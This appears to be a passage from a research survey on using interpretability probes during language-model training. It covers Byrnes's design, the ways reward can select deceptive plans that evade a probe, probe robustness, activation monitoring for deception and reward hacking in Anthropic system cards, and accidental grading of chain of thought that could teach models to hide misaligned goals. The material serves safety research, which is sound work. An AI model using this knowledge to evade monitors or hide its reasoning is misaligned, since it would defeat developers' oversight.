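*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models as developers now train them, but argues that the human brain uses a safer form of the same technique. People can feel distress just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to something inside the brain's own model of the world.

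Byrnes's explanation is that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, and updates beliefs from prediction errors and desires from reward. The desires give each thought or plan a score. In a simplified version, the beliefs are a vector $b_\psi$, the desires are a list of weights $v$, and a plan's score is $v \cdot b_\psi$. A probe reads $b_\psi$ and helps set the reward, but the reward updates only $v$, while prediction errors update the belief weights $\psi$. The reward therefore can't directly change the beliefs in a way that hides them from the probe, either through the reading term or through shared weights.

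On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose the system already has two deceptive plans, one that triggers a deception probe and one that doesn't. If the system happens to try the undetected plan, the reward makes that plan more common, even though it didn't create it. Plans that only partly evade the probe could also earn slightly more reward, gradually leading the system to plans that evade it fully. Byrnes still considers using the probe in training much less obviously doomed than the usual approach, because the reward can't directly rewrite what the system believes.

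The correction is consistent with the experiments that used frozen activations. In PROPEL, for example, the policy learned to write bugs that were too hard, even though each bug's score was stable. In the terms used for internal rewards, Byrnes's design blocks the representation route but leaves the text route open.

RAIL comes closer to the full design. It trains a representation with a separate objective and lets reward update only the policy above it, though its reward doesn't come from a probe. This division would be harder to make in a language model. A commenter named cloud suggests gradient routing, which restricts an update to chosen parameters, but notes that separate parameters for beliefs and desires may not exist. Byrnes acknowledges that the separation is incomplete even in people, who can learn to turn their attention away from whatever would set off an unpleasant reaction,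 and so keep an accurate belief that no longer affects them much.

### Does the probe read something the model needs?

Another commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that compassion survives because an accurate picture of other people's feelings is useful for many other things. On this view, the danger of training on a probe depends on how well the probe captures the model's thinking. If hiding the property would make the model worse at its task, training would tend to preserve the representation. Byrnes replies that the model could keep an accurate representation where the interpretability tool can't detect it, so a particular probe may stop working even though the model still has the information.

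Before training, the Countdown probe identified correct answers almost perfectly, but steering along its direction helped barely more than steering in a random direction. The model probably made little use of the probe's direction when writing its answers, so changing it would have hardly affected them. A steering test before training can find such probes with little compute, but even if a probe passes, the model may have another way to represent the property.

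According to Nanda, a probe has to be very robust if a policy can earn the reward only by defeating it. But if honest work also earns the reward, evading the probe only has to be harder to learn than honest work. This fits Wong and colleagues' results, in which a probe fitted to the specific cheating behaviour kept cheating rare, while a more general probe usually failed.

Even the successful probe's readings of hacked answers fell in runs with new random seeds. A probe can therefore work as a training signal but become less reliable as a monitor in the same run. A developer who sees misbehaviour disappear still has to test the monitor on known examples of that behaviour.

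### What developers say they do

Goodfire argues for using interpretability in training. Its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes breaking a model into parts with known meanings, predicting what each piece of training data would teach it, and intervening to change what it learns. Much of this would not use a probe as a reward. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026), a question posted on the forum LessWrong, asks whether the company is managing the risks properly. One reply predicts that selection pressure will move into the parts of the model that no one understands.

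Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, present activations mainly as material for auditing. The February card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers comparisons of different models' internals and tests that suppress the model's internal representations of being evaluated. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview describes large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning. According to *Section 4b*, an online digest of that card, software periodically sampled transcripts and looked for sparse-autoencoder features linked to concepts such as deception and reward hacking. It flagged transcripts with activations in the top 1%, grouped them, and filtered them for worrying behaviour.

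Such monitoring examines the model during training without making its activations part of the reward. It could still add indirect pressure if Anthropic changes training tasks or removes transcripts because of the findings, and Mowshowitz's rule would count that against it. No major developer's 2026 system card seems to state whether activations served as a training signal, and a section on auditing is not a commitment never to use them as one.

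Developers have been more explicit about written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). In 2025, OpenAI recommended against putting strong optimization pressure on it. But developers can easily break such a policy by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that training against reasoning or interpretability tools sacrifices much of their value for monitoring. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists the exposure of reasoning to grading among the problems in Anthropic's August risk report.

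OpenAI had a similar accident when it graded chains of thought during RL. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training transcripts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It describes how a small exposure could matter. If 0.1% of those transcripts, or 0.0015% of all transcripts, mentioned misaligned goals and the grader marked them down, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goals while its average monitorability score stayed the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered this unlikely. A probe's average AUROC could hide the same kind of loss, so a developer who trains on activations, deliberately or not, needs to test the monitor on the rare behaviours it is meant to catch.
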